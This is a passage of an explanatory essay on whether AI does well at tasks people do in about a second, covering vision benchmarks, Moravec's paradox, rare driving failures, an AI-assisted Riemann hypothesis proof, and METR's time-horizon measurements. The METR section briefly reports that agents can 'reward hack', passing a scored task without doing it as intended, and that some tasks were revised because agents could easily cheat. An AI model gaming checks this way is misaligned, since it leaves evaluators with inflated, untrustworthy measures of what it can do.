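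The human figures in this comparison come from all 315 candidate seeds and the model figures from the final 136, so only the order of the categories can be compared. The later filtering probably did not cause the reversal, since the five models used while writing questions showed the same order on all 315. But the researchers wrote every candidate to make models fail, so an ordinary sample of easy questions could give a weaker correlation.

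Within the benchmark, how easy people found a seed did not predict whether models got it right. They solved 89% of the seeds that all four people had solved and 93% of those that three had solved.

### How much does thinking help?

Thinking helped a great deal with symbols and words but very little with pictures. From low to high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across the 18 models, the average gain was 28.5 points for following unusual constraints and 26.0 points for editing or reversing strings of text, but only 1.9 points for counting objects in an image.

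The gains on text would follow from the argument about serial steps, because reversing a string or sorting a list requires intermediate results. But an answer about a picture depends on what the model extracted from the image, and writing more text does not necessarily improve that.

Models benefited from surprisingly little thinking. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score rose from 74.3% at low effort, where it wrote an average of 14 thinking tokens, to 92.4% at its highest setting, where it wrote 204. Gemini 4 Neon did slightly worse with 9,852 tokens than with 787, though the difference is within the margin of error. At the rough rate of one token per second of human thought, Astra's 204 tokens would correspond to three and a half minutes and Neon's 9,852 to 2.7 hours, on questions that take a person about one minute. Companies count tokens differently, but the differences are too small to explain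 why the conversion fails here.

Some models can also answer without thinking, which is the closest these tests come to a quick human reaction. According to Google's interface, Gemini 4 Argon used no thinking tokens at low effort, and it was right on 88.7% of single attempts, compared with 94.1% at high effort. For the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash, the corresponding figures were 55.0% and 83.8%. A good model can therefore do most of these one-minute tasks immediately, but not reliably, as Argon's family score without thinking was 56.7%.

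### Why pictures are harder

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Part of the reason is that 58% of the questions include a picture, but the top nine models also scored lower on question families with pictures (64% to 89%) than on text-only families (83% to 97%). The most frequent mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In most counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned these causes, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise and attributed 72% of the errors to perception.

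*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had already suggested that AI was weak at vision. It started from children's abilities instead of AI's failures, taking its task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. Its 388 questions include matching an object with its shadow and following one line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% and did worse than six-year-olds.

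Models have since closed much of that gap, partly because researchers learned to show them pictures differently. A vision-language model cuts an image into squares and turns each square into a token. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8, in which each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The model had to count between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. It was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more than ten.

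The information was still there, since a simple program that read the same ten tokens gave the correct count every time. The researchers found that the model's attention moved along by about one token for each number it counted. In a strip with more shapes than tokens, its attention got stuck before the count was complete. If a model in effect counts squares instead of shapes, thinking longer would not help.

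Enlarging the picture spreads the shapes over more tokens. This change alone, with no new training, raised one Qwen model's score on the children's questions from 47.2% to 70.9%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 80.8% when it could also zoom in on parts of the image, still 13 points below the adults' score.

These experiments also qualify the finding that thinking barely helps with vision. With the zoom tool, Kimi K3 scored 58.1% at low effort and 80.8% at maximum effort. Kelly and colleagues did not allow tools, so their models could think about a picture but not zoom in on it. The children's questions may also need more steps, since following a line through a tangle takes longer than reading a color.

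Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six leading models with people on a wider range of visual tasks. The scores of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six on most tasks, were uneven:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0% | 95.8% |
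| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Telling fine details apart | 86.1% | 96.5% |
| Counting | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| Visual recognition | 77.0% | 98.9% |

The human scores come from the original benchmarks, which used different groups of people. Rasheed and colleagues also preferred benchmarks on which models could still improve, so the low figure for recognition does not mean AI has become worse at recognizing the ordinary photographs in ImageNet. Even so, the largest gaps are in tasks that people do mostly by looking, and the model matches or beats people on charts, which take some study.

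The results for reading text show how much the choice of questions can affect scores. Reading text was among the models' worst categories in Humanity's First Exam, but here the best model matches people. Models probably read most text in images well and fail on the unusual lettering that authors find when they search for failures.

### Common sense in a few seconds

Some text questions come closer to Ng's one second than anything in Google's benchmark. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers that people can answer within seconds, such as whether to walk or drive to the lot when returning a rental car. The answer is to drive, because walking would leave the car behind. Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models and reported in March 2026 that such models "routinely fail" questions of this kind.

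Kelly and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail they had changed. A person who has never heard the original riddle has an advantage here, because the familiar answer doesn't come to mind. The reasoning and language group, which includes common sense, has only 18 families of questions. The three best models each scored 88.9% on it, equivalent to answering every question correctly in 16 families and none in the other two.

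## What are the strongest arguments against the rule?

Gary Marcus quoted and rejected the one-second rule in his 2018 critique of deep learning. He wrote that machines could not do many things that people do in a second, "ranging from reliably comprehending the world to understanding sentences". One vision system mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and another described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator. No healthy person would make either mistake. Marcus feared that promises like Ng's would lead to disappointment and a collapse of the field, as in the 1970s.

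AI has since become much better at understanding sentences, which weakens this objection. Several other objections have been weakened less because they concern what a second of human thought measures.

### Skills that evolution made easy

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but that it was difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. If this pattern is general, the tasks people do fastest will be among the last that machines learn, contrary to the one-second rule.

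Moravec's explanation was evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience", he wrote, so people do very difficult things without noticing any effort. He believed abstract thought, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chess, which is not hard as a computation even at a level far above the best human players.

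This explanation is compatible with the hundred-step rule, which does not limit how much work neurons do in parallel or how long evolution took to arrange them.

Robots still fit Moravec's description. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (April 2026), the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture and regularly needs rescuing. The paper adds that no robot can yet make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen, a job that includes cracking the egg and separating the yolk. Robots can repeat precise movements in a controlled setting, but they adapt poorly to new objects, surfaces and forces.

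The best reply is that Ng's rule covers only mental tasks, and making an omelet is mostly physical and takes longer than a second. But a cook also has to judge how firmly to hold the egg, which is a mental task that takes almost no time. For that judgment, Ng's caveat about data defends the rule better than its wording does, because the internet is full of text and pictures but nobody has a comparable collection of data on grips and forces.

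Some researchers doubt that there is any paradox to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it and that it comes from the problems AI researchers choose to discuss. Tasks fall into four groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing tic-tac-toe, measuring how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
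| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and AI, because there is nothing left to find out, or tasks that are hard for both, because there is no progress to report. Suppose there were 100 tasks of each of these kinds, 100 that are easy only for people, and 100 that are easy only for AI. Across all 400, knowing that people find a task easy would not help you predict whether AI does. But if you looked only at the 200 tasks that researchers discuss, every task that is easy for people would be hard for AI.

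Kelly and colleagues found opposite rankings for people and models in Humanity's First Exam, which comes close to the missing test. But they kept only questions that some model had failed, which excluded most questions that are easy for both.

Narayanan also points out that researchers cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. The main ideas had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but nobody had yet run them on graphics chips. Moravec had listed perception among the hardest things to build, yet by 2016 Ng could use vision as a leading example of what AI did well. Narayanan warns that robotics could change just as suddenly. Neither a person's speed nor the paradox is therefore a good guide to which quick skills machines will learn first.

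### Judgments that take weeks to learn

Someone who can answer a question in one second may have spent months learning to do it. A commenter raised this problem in 2023 under a post by Richard Ngo, who had proposed rating AI systems by comparing them with experts given a fixed amount of time, a measure he calls t-AGI. The commenter imagined giving a skilled tinkerer a very strange machine, unlike anything on the internet. The tinkerer takes it apart, tightens and loosens things, and watches how one mechanism affects another. After weeks or months, the tinkerer can answer questions about the machine in a second, far better than a language model could.

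The commenter drew the example from helping to design an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, the commenter could immediately list the pros and cons of a weaker laser, even if the question had never come up before. Timing only the answer leaves out nearly all of the work that made it possible.

Ng wrote of a "typical person", which excludes the most extreme cases, since such a person has never seen the machine and can't answer questions about it in any amount of time. It also excludes the snap judgments of chess grandmasters and string theorists. But ordinary people rely on private experience too. A parent may be able to tell from a single word on the phone that their child is upset. To train a program to do this in the way Ng described, someone would need correctly labeled recordings of that child in many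 moods.

Ngo instead counted the time spent learning as part of the task. Spending a month on original lidar research is a one-month task, and only a system that can match a month of expert work should be able to do it. Testing an AI on exactly the questions that one expert has been studying would be unfair. This is a reasonable defense of his own measure, but it would change Ng's rule a great deal, since many one-second tasks would become tasks of weeks or years.

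The commenter suggested asking instead how long it would take to train a smart recent graduate to do the task, an idea from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. For language models, the question would be about a person who has read the entire internet. Ngo objected that AI could not do many things that a graduate could do with no training.

Much depends on how far reading can replace training. A company can include the manual, the repair records and an engineer's notes in a language model's input. The commenter doubted this would be enough, because no amount of input text would turn GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into its far more capable successor, GPT-3. Agents can also make up for some of the missing experience by experimenting and taking notes when the strange machine is software. With a physical machine, they face the same difficulties as the omelet robot.

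### Rare cases that matter

A driver or a guard watching a screen makes about one judgment a second, or 3,600 an hour. A system that gets 99.9% of them right makes about 3.6 mistakes an hour. At 99.9999%, it makes one about every 278 hours. Most mistakes on the road are harmless but a few are fatal, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

Marcus has pressed this objection for years, often with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They told InfoQ that deep learning is often very effective when it has an immense amount of training data and future cases resemble that data. It works poorly when circumstances change, and the changes that cause problems can be surprising. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis warned that an AI system's "grotesque" errors may be too rare to show up in testing but still cause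 a disaster in use. He cited a fatal crash in which a self-driving car mistook a truck for a billboard above the road. Davis was writing about AI in general, while Marcus directed the criticism at Ng's rule by name.

Driving is difficult in this respect because there are so many kinds of rare event. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that each kind is too unusual to appear in the training data, but together they are common. If there are 10,000 kinds and each occurs once in 100 million miles, a car will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus argued that more complicated domains have more of these surprises.

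Rare failures also make safety slow to prove. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes researchers who calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would average three in 300 million miles, but would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. So even 300 million miles without a fatal crash would be barely enough to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

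When a reporter asked Ng in 2018 about a pedestrian on a pogo stick, he thought the problem was less to build a perfect driving system than to train bystanders to anticipate what the cars would do, according to a passage quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that he wanted pedestrians to behave less erratically and use crosswalks, where software is more likely to identify them. Marcus replied that "the AI we would really need" had not arrived. By proposing this, Ng largely concedes Marcus's point, because a car that needs predictable pedestrians cannot yet do what human drivers do.

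A better reply now is that self-driving cars, according to Narayanan, are already much safer than human drivers, who also make rare and fatal mistakes. Their operators made the problem easier by keeping the cars to limited areas. Even so, it took a long time. Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Rare cases delayed automated driving by years but did not prevent it. Anyone who applies the one-second rule to dangerous work should therefore treat "the near future" with caution.

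### Long tasks that machines find easy

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a person several minutes, but a computer does it in less than a millionth of a second. A chess game between masters can last for hours, but a computer beat the world champion in the 1990s. These examples were familiar long before Ng proposed his rule. One could set them aside because people wrote each program for a single task with fixed rules, whereas Ng was talking about programs that learn from examples.

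Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, its language model, had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. Claude did show that, leaving out the exceptions, at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line. The best earlier result was 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved".

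About three months later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Their checks covered four points:

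- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the argument.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). An independent checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations, the definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and found no errors. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

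Claude had expert help in proving the Riemann Hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. He thinks current AI could not have done it unaided. Alpöge himself says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

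The length of the proof is a poor measure of how much Claude contributed. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need more than 46 years to write 17 million lines. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted most of them were probably unnecessary. A version posted five days later has 76,000 lines, which would take 76 days at the same pace. Typing even that version would be easier than finding the proof, which mathematicians had been trying to do for 167 years.

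This result refutes a claim that many people infer from Ng's rule, that AI cannot do tasks that take people a long time. Ng's own statement was about short tasks, so the result does not refute it. Longer tasks could still usually be harder for AI, because one exception does not disprove a trend.

Defenders of the inferred claim can still make a narrower one, that automatic checking was essential to the result. A proof in Lean is a checkable task, meaning that a computer can score the result automatically and quickly, so a model can try many approaches and find out which steps work. Narayanan contrasts this with legal reasoning, where no system can write millions of arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on each. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that checking was essential. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely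 test", and he considers this dangerous because making better AI is one of those things.

Yudkowsky also answers the suspicion that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. Over three decades, people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

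The proof also bears on the argument about the strange machine. The commenter believed that a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond" language models, and had named building up new fields of mathematics as similar work. Claude's contribution makes that prediction look much less safe. But so far mathematicians can hardly read the proof, so they do not yet know how many new concepts it contains. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still takes thirteen statements as given.

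### What lists of failures show

Many critics base their arguments on absurd mistakes made by AI. In 2015 Marcus and Davis collected questions that people can answer without special training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. In 2018 Marcus still knew of nobody who had even tried to solve such problems with deep learning. Davis later added the question of whether you can fold a watermelon. Chatbots now routinely answer questions like these.

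Much the same happened with Marcus's later lists. In January 2020 he published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and called them a clear sign that researchers should consider investing in other approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In early 2025 he reported mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT, which had left several states out of a table of US states and their incomes. When one of his critics gave the same request to o1, a model that writes out its thinking and was already available for $20 a month, it listed all 50 states.

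That last comparison was informal. Marcus had also asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, but the critic asked about US states instead. Models may also have improved on the published questions partly because the questions, or discussions of them, became training data. Even so, the record counts against treating a current failure as evidence of a permanent limit.

Marcus concluded more broadly from his GPT-3 list that more data makes for a more fluent approximation to language, but "it does not make for trustworthy intelligence". Better scores do not directly refute this, because a system can pass every old test and still fail in new ways. When Marcus and Davis had GPT-3 continue a story about someone who stirs lemonade with a cigarette, it went on to describe the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Leading models rarely produce anything that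 odd today, but they still make mistakes on easy questions that no one would predict from a list of old failures.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a more general account of this in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. AI is "jagged" because it does very well on some problems and fails on others that look similar. A person who is good at one skill is usually good at related ones, but this is often not true of AI. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to ordinary school problems, several models did much worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total.

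Mitchell also explains why good scores can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier questions. A program that classified photographs of skin lesions had partly learned to look for rulers, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one. Quick judgments by a person and a machine can therefore match on every test image for different reasons, then differ when someone photographs a harmless mole next to a ruler.

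AI's uneven abilities weaken the one-second rule because it uses people's experience of a task to predict how well a machine will do it. The best reply is that people's abilities are just as uneven when compared with a machine's. People recognize a face at a glance but cannot multiply two long numbers in their heads, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* concludes that human intelligence is itself specialized. This makes AI's failures easier to understand, but a company that wants to automate a one-second task still has to test the system on that task, including unusual cases, because how easily its employees do the task doesn't show where the system will fail.

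## How is AI measured by the time people need?

Ng drew his line at one second. Richard Ngo's t-AGI measure replaces that line with a scale from one second to one year. He proposed it in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) because he wanted to stop treating general intelligence as something that a system either has or lacks. By his definition, a system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. He gave examples of what this would require:

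| Time t | Tasks on which the system has to beat the experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognizing objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Taking exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Developing a new app, negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
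| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo chose experts because most people have almost no experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming would mean little. The time limit applies only to the experts, so an AI system may run for as long as its operators want. Ngo expected, though, that a system able to do a task would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

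The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can nearly always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require knowing the whole. A commenter objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. An AI that could do every existing job but could not learn new ones would still leave work for people. The objection is a good one because each year of a surgeon's training depends on the years before it, so the training can't be divided among several people.

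Ngo adds a number of people, n, to describe systems that surpass any individual. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year.

### How fast Ngo expected t to grow

In 2023, Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He expected long tasks to be harder for several reasons. Even people struggle to stay coherent over long periods. The longer a language model works on something, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect less data.

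He listed things that neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. They would design, code and distribute whole apps by themselves, though not the most complex ones. They would review papers better than most peer reviewers, and they would beat any person at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in 10 minutes. He expected the best humans to remain better at writing novels and at sticking to a plan over several days.

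The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ngo when AI would be able to work coherently toward a goal for several days. Ngo gave an answer he called "very haphazard". He started from one second in 2023, counted a day as 10,000 seconds and guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put that ability six or seven years away.

Kokotajlo expected the growth in t to speed up. As he understood Ngo's guess, t would be 25 seconds in 2025, 500 seconds in 2027 and a million seconds in 2032. His own guess was 100 seconds in 2025, 2,000 seconds in 2026 and no limit from 2027. He thought that by the time AI could do nearly everything that takes an expert 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour, it would be doing a large part of AI research, and the next increase would come sooner. He also thought that a system very good at half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to handle much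 longer ones. He said this last point was why he disagreed with some other forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who believed that developers would have to do a great deal of training on long tasks.

Nobody has measured t for any AI system. To do so, researchers would have to compare the system with experts on a fair sample of all cognitive tasks, at each length of time.

### METR's tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation group METR, credits Ngo with the proposal to compare AI with people by human time, but narrows the idea to make it measurable. It tests AI systems only on software and research engineering, and it measures each system's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. A system could therefore have a 50% time horizon of ten hours without being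 even a 1-minute AGI.

The original suite had 170 tasks. METR wrote 66 of them itself and calls them software atomic actions. Each is a single step in a developer's work that takes between 1 and 30 seconds, and METR needed them to measure models from before 2023, which could do very little else. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research problems with eight hours for each. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

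| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose the shell script from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md" |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a mistake in the input files for a simulation of molecules |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips |

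The shell-script question is about as close as the suite comes to Ng's rule. A programmer recognizes the ending ".sh" immediately. Someone who has never programmed might not be able to answer at all, so the question is a one-second task for an expert but not for Ng's "typical person". A model that guesses among the four options will also be right a quarter of the time.

A task has to be a single piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 1,000 separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

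### Timing people and running agents

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience, and asked them to finish the tasks as quickly as they could. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. Researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

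Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its averages. The people it timed were new to each task. When METR gave contractors some real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintain that code. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer about two hours, and someone who already knows the project might finish it in much less.

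METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Each agent made about eight rollouts per task in the original study and makes six in METR's more recent tests. All the tasks are checkable, so a program scores each rollout, and METR converts the score into a pass or a fail. Where partial credit is possible, an agent usually passes if it reaches the score the human was asked to reach. In RE-Bench, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

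### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR fits a curve to each agent's results that predicts its probability of success, p, on a task with human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithms cancel, so the exponential is 1 and p is 1/2. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

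Suppose that h is 10 hours and b is 0.6. The predicted success rate is 88% for a one-hour task, 65% for a five-hour task and 35% for a 20-hour task. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8:

- exp(−0.6 × log₂(10/t)) has to equal 1/4, because 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.
- log₂(10/t) is therefore ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.31.
- 10/t is about 2 to the power of 2.31, which is roughly 5, so t is about 2 hours.

The same agent thus has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The models in the original study had similar ratios, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The formula would give a 99% horizon of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a single faulty task could change the result a lot.

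For each agent, a computer searches for the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that are similar to many others in the suite. Each task in a family of 16 similar tasks counts 1/√16, or a quarter, as much as a task with no similar ones. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly redrawn families, tasks and rollouts.

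Improving a model's results on short tasks can lower its 50% horizon. In METR (2026), a staff member changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be fairly flat to allow for a few failures on tasks that should have been very easy, so it also fell slowly among the long tasks. Without those failures, the best fit was steeper. It crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

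A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks can still succeed or fail consistently on most of them. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help only with that last group.

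### A time horizon is not a running time

A ten-hour horizon means that an AI can do tasks that would take a person ten hours, though many people take it to mean that the AI can work unattended for that long. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a ten-hour task in two hours.

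Running for longer doesn't lengthen an agent's time horizon. An agent could run for three days by answering thousands of unrelated emails, which are all short tasks, or by working on one problem that it fails to solve. Reports that agents worked for days without help therefore don't show their time horizon unless they also give the time a person would have needed and how often the agents succeed.

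METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a ten-hour horizon on software tasks does not apply to all mental work.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The horizon of the leading models went from seconds to most of a day in seven years:

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Tasks in METR's suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 170 |
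| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 170 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 228 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At the 16-hour limit | 228 |

GPT-2 came out a little over two years after Ng published his rule, and its 2-second time horizon was close to his one-second limit. By this measure, the rule was a fair description of what language models could do in 2019, if one accepts a 50% success rate.

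METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in many cases because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and that of the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, to 3.5 minutes. A horizon is therefore only meaningful for a particular set of tasks, and a difference of this size between two models measured on different suites may not be real.

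The measurements became less precise as the models improved. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 on the larger suite runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, a factor of about four. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of more than 12. The larger suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

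Such estimates can be far off. By METR's own analysis, 80% of them are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates in the suite are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, which probably makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might shorten their horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

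### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress on skills that matter for AI research, but say this progress has become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's task suite now includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on the tasks that need judgment.

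On tasks with a checkable answer, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a work week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for this figure and for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the length of task that models can finish has grown by a factor of 72,000 since GPT-2, or about 16 doublings.

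The 40-hour figure is rough. Nine days after the update, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) published *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis that accounts for uncertainty in the human times. People work at very different speeds, so if METR happened to time unusually fast or slow people throughout, its horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it.

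The doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the re-analysis. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that varies with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used stronger people for its harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. Difficulty may also rise unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks.

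### How fast horizons are growing

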